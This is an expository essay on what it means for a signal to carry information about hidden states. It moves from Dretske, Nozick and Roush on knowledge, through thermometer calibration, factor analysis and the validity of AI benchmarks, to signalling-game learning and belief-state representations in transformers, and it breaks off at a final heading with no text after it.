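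Shea and colleagues list the final probabilities instead, so their vector for the signal that leaves only the second state is ⟨0, 1, 0, 0⟩. This method has the opposite fault, because even a signal that changes nothing has a list of final probabilities, so they stipulate that such a signal has no informational content. Scarantino keeps both lists. In his example, four states start at 25% each, and a signal changes them to 7%, 80%, 7% and 6%. A full description of the signal's content would include both the second state's new probability, 80%, and the increase from 25%, which is log₂(0.8/0.25), or about 1.7 bits.

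Scarantino's account fits the signals that biologists and psychologists study, such as alarm calls, frowns and tracks in the snow, none of which makes anything certain. He acknowledges that a belief that comes from incremental information need not be knowledge, and that information is no longer independent of anyone who might use it, because it depends on background data. The statistician I. J. Good showed how much background data can matter. Suppose there are only two possible worlds, each with a million birds that aren't crows. The first also has 100 crows, all black. The second has 1,000 black crows and one white one. A randomly chosen bird is about ten times as likely to be a black crow in the second world, so seeing one is evidence *against* the claim that all crows are black. Scarantino replies that once the background data are settled, the information a signal carries relative to them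 is objective.

The xerox principle also fails, even in a weakened form. When someone draws a card from a shuffled deck, learning that it is black raises the probability that it is the ace of spades from 1/52 to 1/26. Learning that it is the ace of spades raises the probability that it is an ace from 1/13 to 1. Yet learning that it is black leaves the probability of an ace at 1/13. So even if each step in a chain raises the probability of the next, the first may not raise the probability of the last.

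### Counterfactuals instead of probabilities

In 2006 the philosophers Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed an account based on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. In outline, a signal carries the information that s is F if the signal would not have occurred had s not been F. The account doesn't require a law connecting the two. It gives the right result for thermometers without using probabilities or referring to what anybody knows or believes. It also allows a gauge to carry the information that a tank is not empty despite the possibility of far-fetched faults, because if the tank had been empty, the spring in the gauge would normally still have worked.

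*Shell games, information, and counterfactuals* (2008) presents Scarantino's objection that the account rejects genuine cases of information. This can happen when the receiver has to combine a signal with what they already know to settle a question. Suppose one of three cans contains petrol. A driver lifts the first can, then the second, and finds both empty. By Dretske's definition, the second can's lightness carries the information that the petrol is in the third. But if the petrol had not been in the third can, it might have been in the first, and the second would have been just as light. The counterfactual that the account requires is therefore false, even though the driver has learned where the petrol is.

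Copied signals cause a problem here too. A car's back-seat display might follow the fuel gauge but freeze at "full" to save power when the tank is empty. Suppose the tank is now full, and a loose wire is the most likely reason the gauge would stop reading "full". If the gauge had not read "full", the display would not have either, so the display carries information about the gauge. If the tank had been empty, the gauge would not have read "full", so the gauge carries information about the tank. But if the tank had been empty, the display would still have read "full", so it carries no information about the tank.

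### Tracking and knowledge

Dretske wanted a strict definition because he planned to use it to define knowledge. In his theory, a person knows by perception that s is F when the information that s is F causes them to believe it. The feature of the signal that carries the information must cause the belief. If a friend has agreed to give three quick knocks, a pause and three more, a listener who believes the friend is there because of that pattern knows it, but a listener who would have believed it after any knock doesn't, even if the friend gave the agreed pattern.

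Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a chapter from a book of 1981, uses counterfactuals instead. A person knows that p if p is true, the person believes p, and two further conditions hold:

- If p were not true, the person would not believe p.
- If p were true, the person would believe p.

A belief that meets both conditions *tracks* the truth. A true belief can still fail the second condition, which has to hold in slightly different circumstances as well as the actual ones. In one example, a dictator has been killed. The newspapers report it, then falsely deny it, and everyone who sees the denial stops believing the first report. One person happens to miss the denial and still believes the truth. This person would not believe the dictator was dead if he were alive, but they could so easily have seen the denial that Nozick doesn't count the belief as knowledge.

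It is also not enough for a fact to cause the belief in it. Scientists could stimulate the brain of someone floating in a tank and give them the belief that they are floating in a tank. The fact helps to cause the belief, which they would not have without the tank. But the scientists could just as well have given them a different belief, so this one fails the second condition.

Nozick's conditions also imply that an alternative is relevant if it would or might be the case if p were false. For example, Henry sees a barn from the road in an area full of papier-mâché copies. If the object weren't a barn, it might well be a copy, and Henry would still believe it was a barn, so he doesn't know that it is one. If the only copies were in another country, they would make no difference. This test is more definite than Dretske's choice of channel conditions, which is partly practical.

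The drawback of Nozick's conditions is that they allow people to know something without knowing what obviously follows from it. Under these conditions, someone can know that there is a table in front of them but not that they aren't a brain in a vat, since a brain in a vat would also believe it wasn't one. *Tracking the Evidence* describes a more ordinary case from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone in an area with fake barns, none of them red, can know that there is a red barn in front of them but not that there is a barn.

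Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, keeps the idea of tracking but replaces the counterfactuals with conditional probabilities:

P(no belief in p | p is false) > s

P(belief in p | p is true) > t

The thresholds s and t depend on how much false positives and false negatives matter to whoever is judging. The usual way to assess a counterfactual is to ask what happens in the situations most similar to the actual one, but Roush thinks similarity is the wrong test. She imagines a tiny cosmic ray that vaporises a tree and then happens to look exactly like it. That world is more similar to ours than one in which landscapers dug up the tree and drove it away. Yet the possibility of such a ray doesn't stop anyone from knowing that there is a tree, because it is too improbable. With conditional probabilities, every situation counts in proportion to how likely it is.

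To avoid the problem with barns, Roush adds that people also know anything they believe because they know it follows from other things they know. She points out that theories based on reliable ways of forming beliefs need a similar addition, because two processes that are each just reliable enough can combine into one that isn't. The same difficulty led Dretske to require a probability of 1.

Critics doubt that Roush's addition is enough. Arló-Costa (2006), reviewing her book *Tracking Truth* under the same title, notes that it treats belief as a willingness to bet at odds of at least 19 to 1, which means a probability of at least 95%. Suppose p and q are both true with probability 90%, only p with 5% and only q with 5%. A person who assigns these probabilities believes p and believes q, but doesn't believe "p and q", because its probability is only 90%. Dretske's argument about pairs of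 facts therefore applies here too. Arló-Costa also objects that conditional probabilities follow a different logic from counterfactuals, and that Roush never settles whose probabilities she means.

### A gauge that is right 99% of the time

The conditions for tracking apply to a gauge's needle as well as to a belief. Suppose a hire firm has 1,000 cars, 990 with full tanks and 10 with empty ones, and there are three kinds of fuel gauge. A stuck gauge always points to "full". A sticky gauge points to "full" for every full tank, but also for six of the ten empty ones. A jittery gauge is right 96% of the time, whether the tank is full or empty.

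| Gauge | Right about full tanks | Right about empty tanks | Right across the fleet | Right if half the cars were empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 100% | 0% | 99% | 50% |
| Sticky | 100% | 40% | 99.4% | 70% |
| Jittery | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The stuck gauge carries no information on any of these accounts, although it is right 99% of the time. It is like a lottery player's belief that their ticket will lose, which they would hold just as firmly if the ticket were going to win.

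When the sticky gauge points to "full", the probability that the tank is full rises from 99% to 99.4%. On Scarantino's account, the reading carries incremental information, though less than 0.01 bits, and has very high overall support. On Dretske's account, it doesn't carry the information that the tank is full. The gauge also doesn't track a full tank, because if the tank were empty, the needle would probably still point to "full". Roush's first condition concerns the probability that the needle wouldn't point to "full" if the tank were empty, which is 0.4, far below a threshold of 0.95.

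Only the jittery gauge passes both of Roush's conditions at that threshold, despite being right less often than the other two. It also carries the most mutual information about the tank, at 0.04 bits compared with 0.03 for the sticky gauge and none for the stuck one. But even though the jittery gauge tracks the tank, its "empty" reading is usually wrong. It points to "empty" on about 49 cars, and only about 10 of those have empty tanks.

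## How to check a proxy for something nobody can observe

The hire firm can rate its fuel gauges only because somebody can put a dipstick in each tank. Many hidden states, such as the temperature of a room or a student's understanding of physics, cannot be observed directly and compared with the proxy.

Scientists who want to measure a quantity they can't observe, such as temperature, infer it from something they can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference needs a law that connects the two, but testing the law would take values of both, and the scientists have values of only one. This is the philosopher Hasok Chang's statement of the problem, as given in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on his history of thermometry.

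Thermometer makers faced this problem when they tried different liquids. They marked the freezing and boiling points of water on each instrument and divided the distance between them into equal degrees. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50°C, an alcohol thermometer reads 44°C and a water thermometer reads 26°C. Each would be right if its liquid expanded evenly with temperature, but checking which liquid does so seems to require a thermometer already known to be right.

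### Testing thermometers against each other

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to get round the problem by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He calculated that the mixture should settle halfway between the two, at 40 degrees on his scale. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied the mixture was hotter than De Luc thought, and René-Just Haüy's implied it was cooler.

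In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers for *comparability*. If temperature is a real physical quantity, it has only one value in a given situation, so thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made from one kind of glass read 360.5°C and one made from another kind read 354°C. Air thermometers passed. Regnault varied how dense the air inside them was, and at temperatures up to 340°C their readings differed by no more than about 0.3°C.

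Regnault's test needed almost no theory of heat, but passing it doesn't prove much. Gauges all stuck on "full" would pass. Granados Mateo writes in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had shown only that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals. Regnault was also lucky to get a clear result, since two types of thermometer could each have been consistent while disagreeing with the other.

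Support from theory came later. In 1854 William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, defined temperature without reference to any particular substance. If a perfectly reversible engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at temperature T₂, then

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Nobody can build such an engine, but a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give the same scale. Thomson and James Joule tested how far real gases differ from an ideal one by passing them through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, but a real one should cool slightly. According to their results, which the NYU notes reproduce, the air thermometer is within about 0.04°C of Thomson's scale between 0 and 100°C, and reads about 0.4°C too low at 300°C. Regnault could not have found this error by comparing air thermometers with each other, because they all had it.

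These calculations relied on readings from ordinary thermometers, so some circularity remained. To address this, physicists could assume that the air thermometer was nearly right, use it to estimate its own error, recalibrate it and repeat. Chang calls this *epistemic iteration* and, according to the NYU notes, compares it to a pair of scratched glasses through which the wearer can see the scratches.

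Philosophers disagree about whether such corrections bring readings closer to a true temperature. Chang thinks scientists can't judge progress that way, because nobody can compare a reading with the truth. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, replies that agreement between very different methods is evidence of a fact that doesn't depend on any of them. His main example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the random jitter of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan, who treated the jitter as noise, calculated it from the charge on an electron, which he measured with oil drops. Both methods assumed that matter consists of particles, so Isaac doesn't count their agreement as evidence for that. But neither method assumed the number's value. His argument is convincing here because the two methods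 were prone to such different errors, but it would be much weaker for two air thermometers.

### Three indicators and one hidden cause

Statisticians have a version of this reasoning that gives exact figures. University of Toronto's *Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (2015) derives it for three *indicators*, or signals of the same hidden quantity. Suppose a school assesses its students' understanding of physics, X, with two written papers, S₁ and S₂, and a practical exam, S₃. Rescale everything to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

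S₁ = λ₁X + e₁

S₂ = λ₂X + e₂

S₃ = λ₃X + e₃

Each λ is a *loading*, the correlation between an indicator and X. Each e is an error, here the part of a mark unrelated to understanding, such as points from a lucky guess. The errors are independent of X and of each other, so X screens off each exam from the others.

The correlation between the two papers is the average of S₁ × S₂:

r₁₂ = average of (λ₁λ₂X² + λ₁Xe₂ + λ₂Xe₁ + e₁e₂) = λ₁λ₂

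This works because X² averages 1 and, thanks to independence, the last three terms average 0. In the same way, r₁₃ = λ₁λ₃ and r₂₃ = λ₂λ₃. Two exams would give one equation with two unknowns, but three exams give three equations with three unknowns, and the solution is

r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃ = (λ₁λ₂)(λ₁λ₃) / (λ₂λ₃) = λ₁²

Suppose the papers have a correlation of 0.56 with each other, and correlations of 0.48 and 0.42 with the practical. Then:

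- λ₁² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so λ₁ = 0.8
- λ₂² = 0.56 × 0.42 / 0.48 = 0.49, so λ₂ = 0.7
- λ₃² = 0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.36, so λ₃ = 0.6

The school now has an estimate of how closely each exam tracks something it has never observed. If the marks and the understanding follow a bell curve, the first paper carries about 0.74 bits of information about X and the practical about 0.32. But the squared loadings don't determine the signs. Three negative loadings would fit equally well, and X would then be a lack of understanding, so someone has to decide what to call it.

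### Errors in common

Now suppose that both papers are long and favour fast readers, while the practical involves hardly any reading. The errors e₁ and e₂ then tend to rise and fall together, and their product no longer averages 0. Say that the true loadings are 0.6, 0.525 and 0.8, and that reading speed adds 0.245 to the correlation between the papers:

- r₁₂ = 0.6 × 0.525 + 0.245 = 0.56
- r₁₃ = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
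- r₂₃ = 0.525 × 0.8 = 0.42

These are the same correlations as before. A school that used the formula would conclude that the practical was its worst exam when it was the best, and testing more students would only make the school more confident in that conclusion. Finding the three loadings uses all three correlations, so none is left to test the assumption that the errors are independent.

The data reveal a problem only when they produce an impossible estimate. If the correlation between the papers had been 0.9, λ₁² would have been 1.03, but λ₁ is a correlation and cannot be greater than 1. The psychologist David Kenny lists this as a Heywood case, which may mean the model is wrong.

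A fourth exam can help, because four loadings then have to explain six correlations. This makes it possible to test the model's fit, as a textbook chapter from the University of Toronto notes. With independent errors, r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ must all be equal. If the school adds an oral exam with a loading of 0.5 and an independent error, r₁₂r₃₄ is 0.224 and the other two products are 0.126, so the school can tell that something is wrong. But if all four exams rewarded reading speed and understanding in the same proportion, the products would be equal, and the formula would give each exam's correlation with a blend of speed and understanding.

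Shared errors are a real problem when meteorologists use the three-indicator method to check satellite measurements of wind. In *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products*, Balasubramaniam and Ruf (2025) compared three satellite instruments and a weather model at about two million matching times and places over the ocean. The instruments work on different physical principles, but their errors were correlated. Some of this correlation could come from estimating each instrument's errors against the same imperfect reference. But the weather model also takes in readings from two of the instruments, and the developers of the third used the model to calibrate it. In simulations, correlated errors made the method's estimates badly wrong, while changing the distribution of wind speeds usually changed them by only a few per cent.

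Medical researchers sometimes have to estimate the accuracy of several diagnostic tests without a definitive test to compare them with. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas for doing this with three tests, but concludes that they have no basis unless the tests' errors are independent. Errors can easily be related, since two tests may detect the same substance in the blood, or all of them may miss mild cases. Paul Albert and Lori Dodd found in 2004 that data can hardly ever distinguish between rival assumptions about how the errors are related. But according to the NIH, they later showed that the choice of assumption matters little if even a small percentage of patients also have a definitive test. Otherwise, researchers have to rely on what they know about how the tests work.

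### What makes a test valid

Psychologists rarely have a definitive measure of the attribute they want to test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way to validate a test without one. A *construct* is an attribute that a theory postulates, such as anxiety. The theory places it in a network of expected relations with other constructs and with observable things. For example, scores on an anxiety test should rise before an operation and correlate with other measures of anxiety, but not much with vocabulary. The more of these predictions hold, the stronger the evidence for the test's *construct validity*. When a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be at fault, so psychologists have to be ready to revise either.

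Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think this approach concentrates on the evidence for validity and neglects what validity is. On their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Early mercury thermometers were therefore valid before anyone could show it. If the attribute does not exist, a test of it is invalid however well its scores fit the network.

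Dretske's example of two rooms with one heating system shows why the cause of a reading matters. The readings of a thermometer in one room mostly behave as we would expect from a thermometer in the other. But the other room's temperature doesn't cause those readings, so on the causal view the thermometer is not a valid measure of it. That seems right for anyone who plans to change the other room's temperature, because opening a window there would cool the room without changing the reading.

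But the causal view doesn't explain how to find out whether an attribute exists. Psychologists who try to find out will mostly need the kinds of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl recommended. Even that evidence is often missing. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks to quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

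The usual evidence also has a limit. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom and colleagues argue that a model of differences between people doesn't support causal claims about any one person. Even if anxious people score higher than calm people, a person's score may not fall when they become less anxious.

### Do AI benchmarks measure what they name?

AI developers test language models on *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks, and often treat the scores as measures of abilities such as reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.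 The figures are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same article agreed only moderately.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for the hidden causes behind the scores on a public leaderboard. Ordinary factor models, which extend the three-indicator method to many indicators, produced one dominant factor. It appears to reflect the size of the language models rather than general intelligence. Larger models tend to do better on all sorts of tasks, so size can produce correlations between benchmarks, just as reading speed did between the written papers.

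In Kearns's alternative model, size influences several capabilities, which influence the scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappears, and the model fits the data better relative to its complexity. Its capability estimates also predict scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than those of a rival method that ignores measurement error.

This is good evidence by Cronbach and Meehl's standard, because the network now covers more and its predictions hold for new cases. The causal standard is harder to meet. Benchmarks are arguably a valid measure of a model's size, because size exists and affects the scores, though developers can count the parameters directly. A better fit doesn't show whether the estimated capabilities exist and cause the scores.

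The link with size doesn't rule out that the dominant factor was an ability either, since larger models might score higher because size gives them a general ability. Similarly, a thermometer's reading rises when the boiler burns more gas, but it still measures the temperature of the house. Stronger evidence would come from changing one supposed capability while keeping size the same, and checking whether only the scores that should depend on it change.

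### Outside the conditions of the check

These methods show how a proxy behaves only under the conditions in which somebody checked it. Regnault's comparisons stopped at about 340°C, as the NYU notes point out, so they gave no direct evidence about air thermometers in a pottery kiln. Bean and colleagues make a similar point about AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so an AI model's score may not predict how well the model would do with larger numbers.

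The school's loadings also come from students who had no special reason to practise reading quickly. If the school drops the practical and gives prizes for the written papers, students can raise their marks by learning to read faster, and the old correlations won't show how much worse the marks have become as a measure of physics.

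## How learning and selection produce signals that track hidden states

The alarm calls of vervet monkeys track snakes that the listening monkeys haven't seen, although nobody designed the calls. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game that helps to explain how such signals can arise. Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, contrast it with Shannon's theory, which took a sender and a receiver for granted and asked what the channel between them could carry. Lewis instead assumed the channel and asked why anyone would send signals or act on them.

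Each round of the simplest version has four steps:

1. Chance picks one of two hidden states. Say that a car's tank is either full or empty, with equal probability.
2. A sender observes the state and picks one of two signals. A mechanic checks the tank and switches on a red or a green lamp.
3. A receiver, who sees only the signal, picks one of two acts. A driver either sets off or refuels.
4. Both get a reward if the act suits the state, and nothing otherwise.

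At first the colours mean nothing. Red could come to mean empty and green full, or the reverse. Lewis called these two perfect codes *signalling systems*. But the mechanic could also pick lamps at random while the driver ignores them. That is an equilibrium too, since neither can do better unless the other changes too. So the players won't necessarily find a perfect code, even though two exist.

### A code from four urns

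In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues study players who learn only from their rewards. The mechanic has one urn for full tanks and one for empty tanks, and each starts with a red ball and a green ball. The driver has one urn for each lamp colour, and each starts with a "set off" ball and a "refuel" ball. A player chooses by drawing a ball at random from the relevant urn. Both players then put their balls back, and only if they succeeded does each add another of the same kind.

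Suppose the first tank is empty, the mechanic draws red and the driver draws "refuel". The mechanic's urn for empty tanks now holds two red balls and one green, so the mechanic has a two-thirds chance of drawing red for the next empty tank. The driver's urn for red lamps likewise gains a "refuel" ball. If the next tank is full, and green and "set off" earn a reward, the other two urns each gain a matching ball. The table shows what happens if every later reward also reinforces this code.

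| Rewards so far in each state | Chance that the mechanic follows the code | Chance of success | Information the lamp carries about the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 1 | 67% | 56% | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 92% | 85% | 0.59 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 0.92 bits |

Real runs are messier, because some early rewards go to the other code. To show that one code wins anyway, Argiento and colleagues use the quantity

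Q = (empty, red) × (full, green) − (empty, green) × (full, red)

where each bracket is a share of all the balls in the mechanic's urns. For example, (empty, red) is the share that are red balls in the urn for empty tanks. Q is zero when the lamp carries no information. Random draws move it off zero, and from then on rewards tend to push it further in the same direction. A mechanic who leans towards red for empty tanks makes "refuel" the better response to red, and a driver who refuels on red makes red the better signal for an empty tank. The success rate approaches 100% with probability 1, and each code wins half the time.

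Neither player needs to know the rules, or even that there is another player. Learning can be slow, though. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran this game 1,000 times, and three runs still had success rates below 80% after a million rounds. Those three also approached a perfect code eventually.

Natural selection can do the same work without any learning by individuals. In the *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of selection in large populations, the share xᵢ of a strategy changes at the rate

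dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (average payoff of strategy i − average payoff in the population)

Suppose 60% of drivers refuel on red and set off on green, and the rest do the reverse. Mechanics who use red for empty tanks then succeed 60% of the time, and those who use green succeed 40%, so the first group grows. As it grows, the drivers who refuel on red succeed more often, which favours them too. Imitating successful people can have a similar effect.

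### When no perfect code emerges

The result depends heavily on there being two equally likely states. Suppose 90% of tanks are full. A driver who always sets off is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, refuelling on red is better only if the mechanic is more than nine times as likely to show red for an empty tank as for a full one. Before the mechanic's habits are that reliable, the driver does best to ignore the lamp, and a mechanic whose lamp is ignored has no reason to become reliable. (If half the tanks were empty, any lean at all would be worth following.)

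Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, explains that some populations get stuck this way under the replicator dynamics. Random mutation can free them, because it keeps a few receivers responding to signals. In *Some dynamics of signaling games*, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014) report that nearly all populations reach a perfect code if mutation among receivers is frequent enough compared with mutation among senders. Below that threshold, some populations still settle into a state where nearly all receivers ignore the signal.

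With three or more states, learners can fail even when all the states are equally likely. Barrett counted a run as a failure if its success rate was below 80% after a million rounds. About 10% of runs failed with three states, 22% with four and 59% with eight. In a typical failure with three states, the sender uses two signals for state A and a single signal for both B and C. The players then succeed two-thirds of the time. If the sender tries to separate B from C by using one of A's signals for C, it earns nothing, because the receiver responds to both of A's signals with the act for A.

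Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, prove that learning can settle permanently on imperfect signalling. In a graph that links each state to every signal the sender keeps using for it, any pattern of links can be the final one, with positive probability, if every state and signal has a link and each connected cluster contains only one state or only one signal. The chance of success still rises on average from round to round, but it may level off below 100%.

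Imperfect codes can still track the state. The three-state failure carries 0.92 of a possible 1.58 bits, and every system that Barrett simulated with equally likely states eventually did better than chance. Perfect codes were less common when the states were not equally likely. Out of 100 three-state runs for each set of probabilities, 92 reached a perfect code when the states were equally likely, 42 did when the probabilities were 50%, 25% and 25%, and none did when they were 80%, 10% and 10%. In 37 of the 80/10/10 runs, the success rate was 80%, which the receiver could have achieved by ignoring the signals.

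A spare signal can help by filling a gap in the code. With three states, adding a fourth signal cut the failure rate from about 12% to 1.5%. Forgetting also helped. With four states, the share of successful runs rose from 78% to 99% when players removed a ball after each failure as well as adding one after each success. The same rule made results worse with eight states, where the best results came from adding two balls for a success and removing one for a failure.

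### Partly opposed interests

So far the mechanic and the driver have wanted the same thing. Shea and colleagues discuss a game in which the sender and receiver sometimes want different things. It has three equally likely states. In state 3 both players prefer the same act, which gives each of them 10 points. In states 1 and 2 the receiver prefers a different act for each state, which gives the receiver 10 points and the sender 2. A compromise act gives the sender 10 points and the receiver 8 in either state. The sender does best by using one signal for state 3 and another for states 1 and 2. A receiver who can't tell state 1 from state 2 would average only 5 points by guessing, so it chooses the compromise. The signals carry only 0.92 bits of information about the state, because the sender gains by not revealing whether it is state 1 or state 2.

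In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) looked for a general relation between shared interests and information. Their measure, C, compares how the two players rank the possible acts in each state. It ranges from 0, when the rankings are completely reversed, to 1, when they fully agree. With three acts, there are three pairs to compare in each state. If the players disagree about two pairs in one state, none in the second and two in the third, they disagree on 4 of 9 comparisons, so C is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated 1,500 random games at each level of C. At higher levels, more of the games had an equilibrium in which receivers used informative signals.

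An equilibrium may exist without any population reaching it, so Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, simulated the replicator dynamics from 1,000 random starting points for each game. They found the same relation, but signals also stayed informative in a few simulations with C at zero. In one, senders and receivers kept changing their signals and responses to exploit each other, while the information that acts carried about states stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 bits. No informative signalling survived at zero when the simulations included mutation, so these cases seem too fragile to explain much in nature.

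Small populations can be more honest than the equilibria suggest. Huttegger and colleagues describe a game in which the sender always wants the "high" act, while the receiver wants it only in the high state, which occurs 40% of the time. No equilibrium of this game has informative signals. Yet with strong selection and rare mutation, a small population spends 57% of its time signalling perfectly. A move from no information to perfect signalling raises the sender's average payoff from 0.48 to 0.88, while cheating after that raises it only to 1, so the first change spreads more readily than the second. The effect fades as the population grows. (Costs that fall more heavily on some senders than others can also keep signals honest.)

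Even complete agreement doesn't guarantee informative signals. In 165 of the 1,500 games with C at 1, no simulation produced any. In each of these games, the same act was best in every state, so the receiver had nothing to gain from learning the state.

### Is pressure for success pressure for accuracy?

Those 165 games suggest that learning and selection produce signals about hidden states only as far as the states affect payoffs. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman draws a more radical conclusion about perception. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a 2021 paper he wrote with Chetan Prakash and three others, presents a theorem comparing two strategies for choosing between options based on what an animal perceives. An animal using the "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each perception, then picks the option whose most probable state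 has the highest payoff. An animal using the "Fitness-only" strategy picks the option with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose an animal sees a green patch and a red patch. The green patch has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing. The red patch has a 60% chance of being worth 8 and is otherwise worth 7. Truth compares the most likely payoffs, 10 and 8, and chooses green, while Fitness-only compares the average payoffs, 6 and 7.6, and chooses red. Across all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, the theorem gives a probability of at least (N − 3)/(N − 1) that Fitness-only strictly beats Truth, where N is the number of different perceptions the animal can have. This lower bound is 80% for 11 perceptions and 98% for 101.

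The mathematics doesn't support a conclusion as strong as the title. Truth loses in the example because it keeps only its best guess. An animal that kept all the probabilities and weighed them by payoff would also choose red, and this is how Fitness-only gets its averages. So the winning strategy depends on information about the world.

Hoffman has a better case when an animal can make only a few distinctions. Suppose the oxygen level in a pond is low, medium or high with equal probability, and only the medium level is safe for a fish. If the fish has a sense with just two readings, selection favours one that separates "safe" from "deadly", grouping low with high, over a less useful one that separates "low" from "not low". Both senses carry 0.92 bits about the oxygen level, so the useful one tracks a hidden state just as well as the other. But it doesn't preserve the order of the levels,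 so the fish can't use it to tell too little oxygen from too much.

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), Manolo Martínez argues that Hoffman's reasoning applies only to animals that act on a single cue. Something's usefulness often depends on several facts that the animal learns separately. For example, an animal might lack either water or salt, and a patch of ground might offer one or the other, with all four combinations equally likely. The most useful visual signal is one that shows what the patch offers, so selection for usefulness produces a signal of an objective fact. This signal carries one bit about the patch but no information about whether the patch is worth visiting, because that also depends on what the animal lacks. To judge that, the animal must combine the signal with its sense of its own needs.

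The dispute depends on whether the payoff is a fixed function of the state that the signal tracks. If it is, the signal needs only the distinctions that affect the payoff under that function. If the payoff also depends on needs or circumstances that vary independently, the signal has to preserve every distinction that matters in any of them. The second assumption is more realistic for animals with varied lives, but even these animals have no reason to track differences that never affect what they should do.

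### Beliefs about hidden states in a transformer

A system that learns to predict a sequence is under a similar pressure, because a distinction that doesn't affect the next prediction may matter for later ones. Suppose a source repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and then a random binary digit. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle starts gives the next digit a 50% chance of being 0. After seeing a 0 and then a 1, the observer knows that the random digit comes next. The chance of a 0 is still 50%, but the observer now also knows that the digit after that will be 0.

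The source is a simple *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol, or *token*, at each move. The observer's *belief state* is the list of probabilities for the hidden states given the tokens so far. Let η be this list, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table of the probabilities that the process emits token x while moving from one given state to another. When x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state

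η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, come to represent these beliefs when trained only to predict the next token. Their main test was the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. Each token gives only partial evidence about the current state. Every belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one of the three states. The points that the update rule can reach form a fractal, a pattern of smaller and smaller copies of itself.

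After training, the researchers fed the network all possible input sequences and recorded its *activations*, the 64 numbers in its final layer at each position. They also calculated the correct belief state for each input. They then used linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that best predicted the belief b from the activations a:

b ≈ Wa + c

The predictions formed the fractal when plotted in the triangle. The network had received only tokens, not the hidden states or the correct beliefs.

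A regression from 64 numbers to three might produce a pattern by chance, so Shai and colleagues ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Another process tested whether the network kept distinctions that don't affect the next token. The process emits two random digits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The final layer didn't represent these beliefs well, but the activations of all the layers together did. Distances between the correct belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while differences in next-token predictions explained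 31%. This fits the argument about varied payoffs, in that the network keeps some distinctions because it will need them later.

These networks were tiny, and the processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. The regression also shows only that the beliefs can easily be read off the activations, not how the network calculates them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers, Filan and Shai, 2025) offers a partial explanation. A transformer's attention mechanism handles earlier tokens in parallel, so it can't simply apply Bayes' rule to one token after another. The four researchers found that it carries out a partial, parallel version of the update, and that this constraint predicts the patterns in the network's intermediate layers.

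Size is a harder problem, because natural language has far more hidden states than a network has activations. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai and other colleagues studied processes made of several independent parts. A network could represent the probability of every combination of the parts' states, which takes exponentially more dimensions as parts are added, or it could represent the probabilities for each part separately. The trained networks represented each part separately. Early in training they did this even when the parts weren't quite independent, which made them somewhat less accurate.

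### Must a capable agent contain a model?

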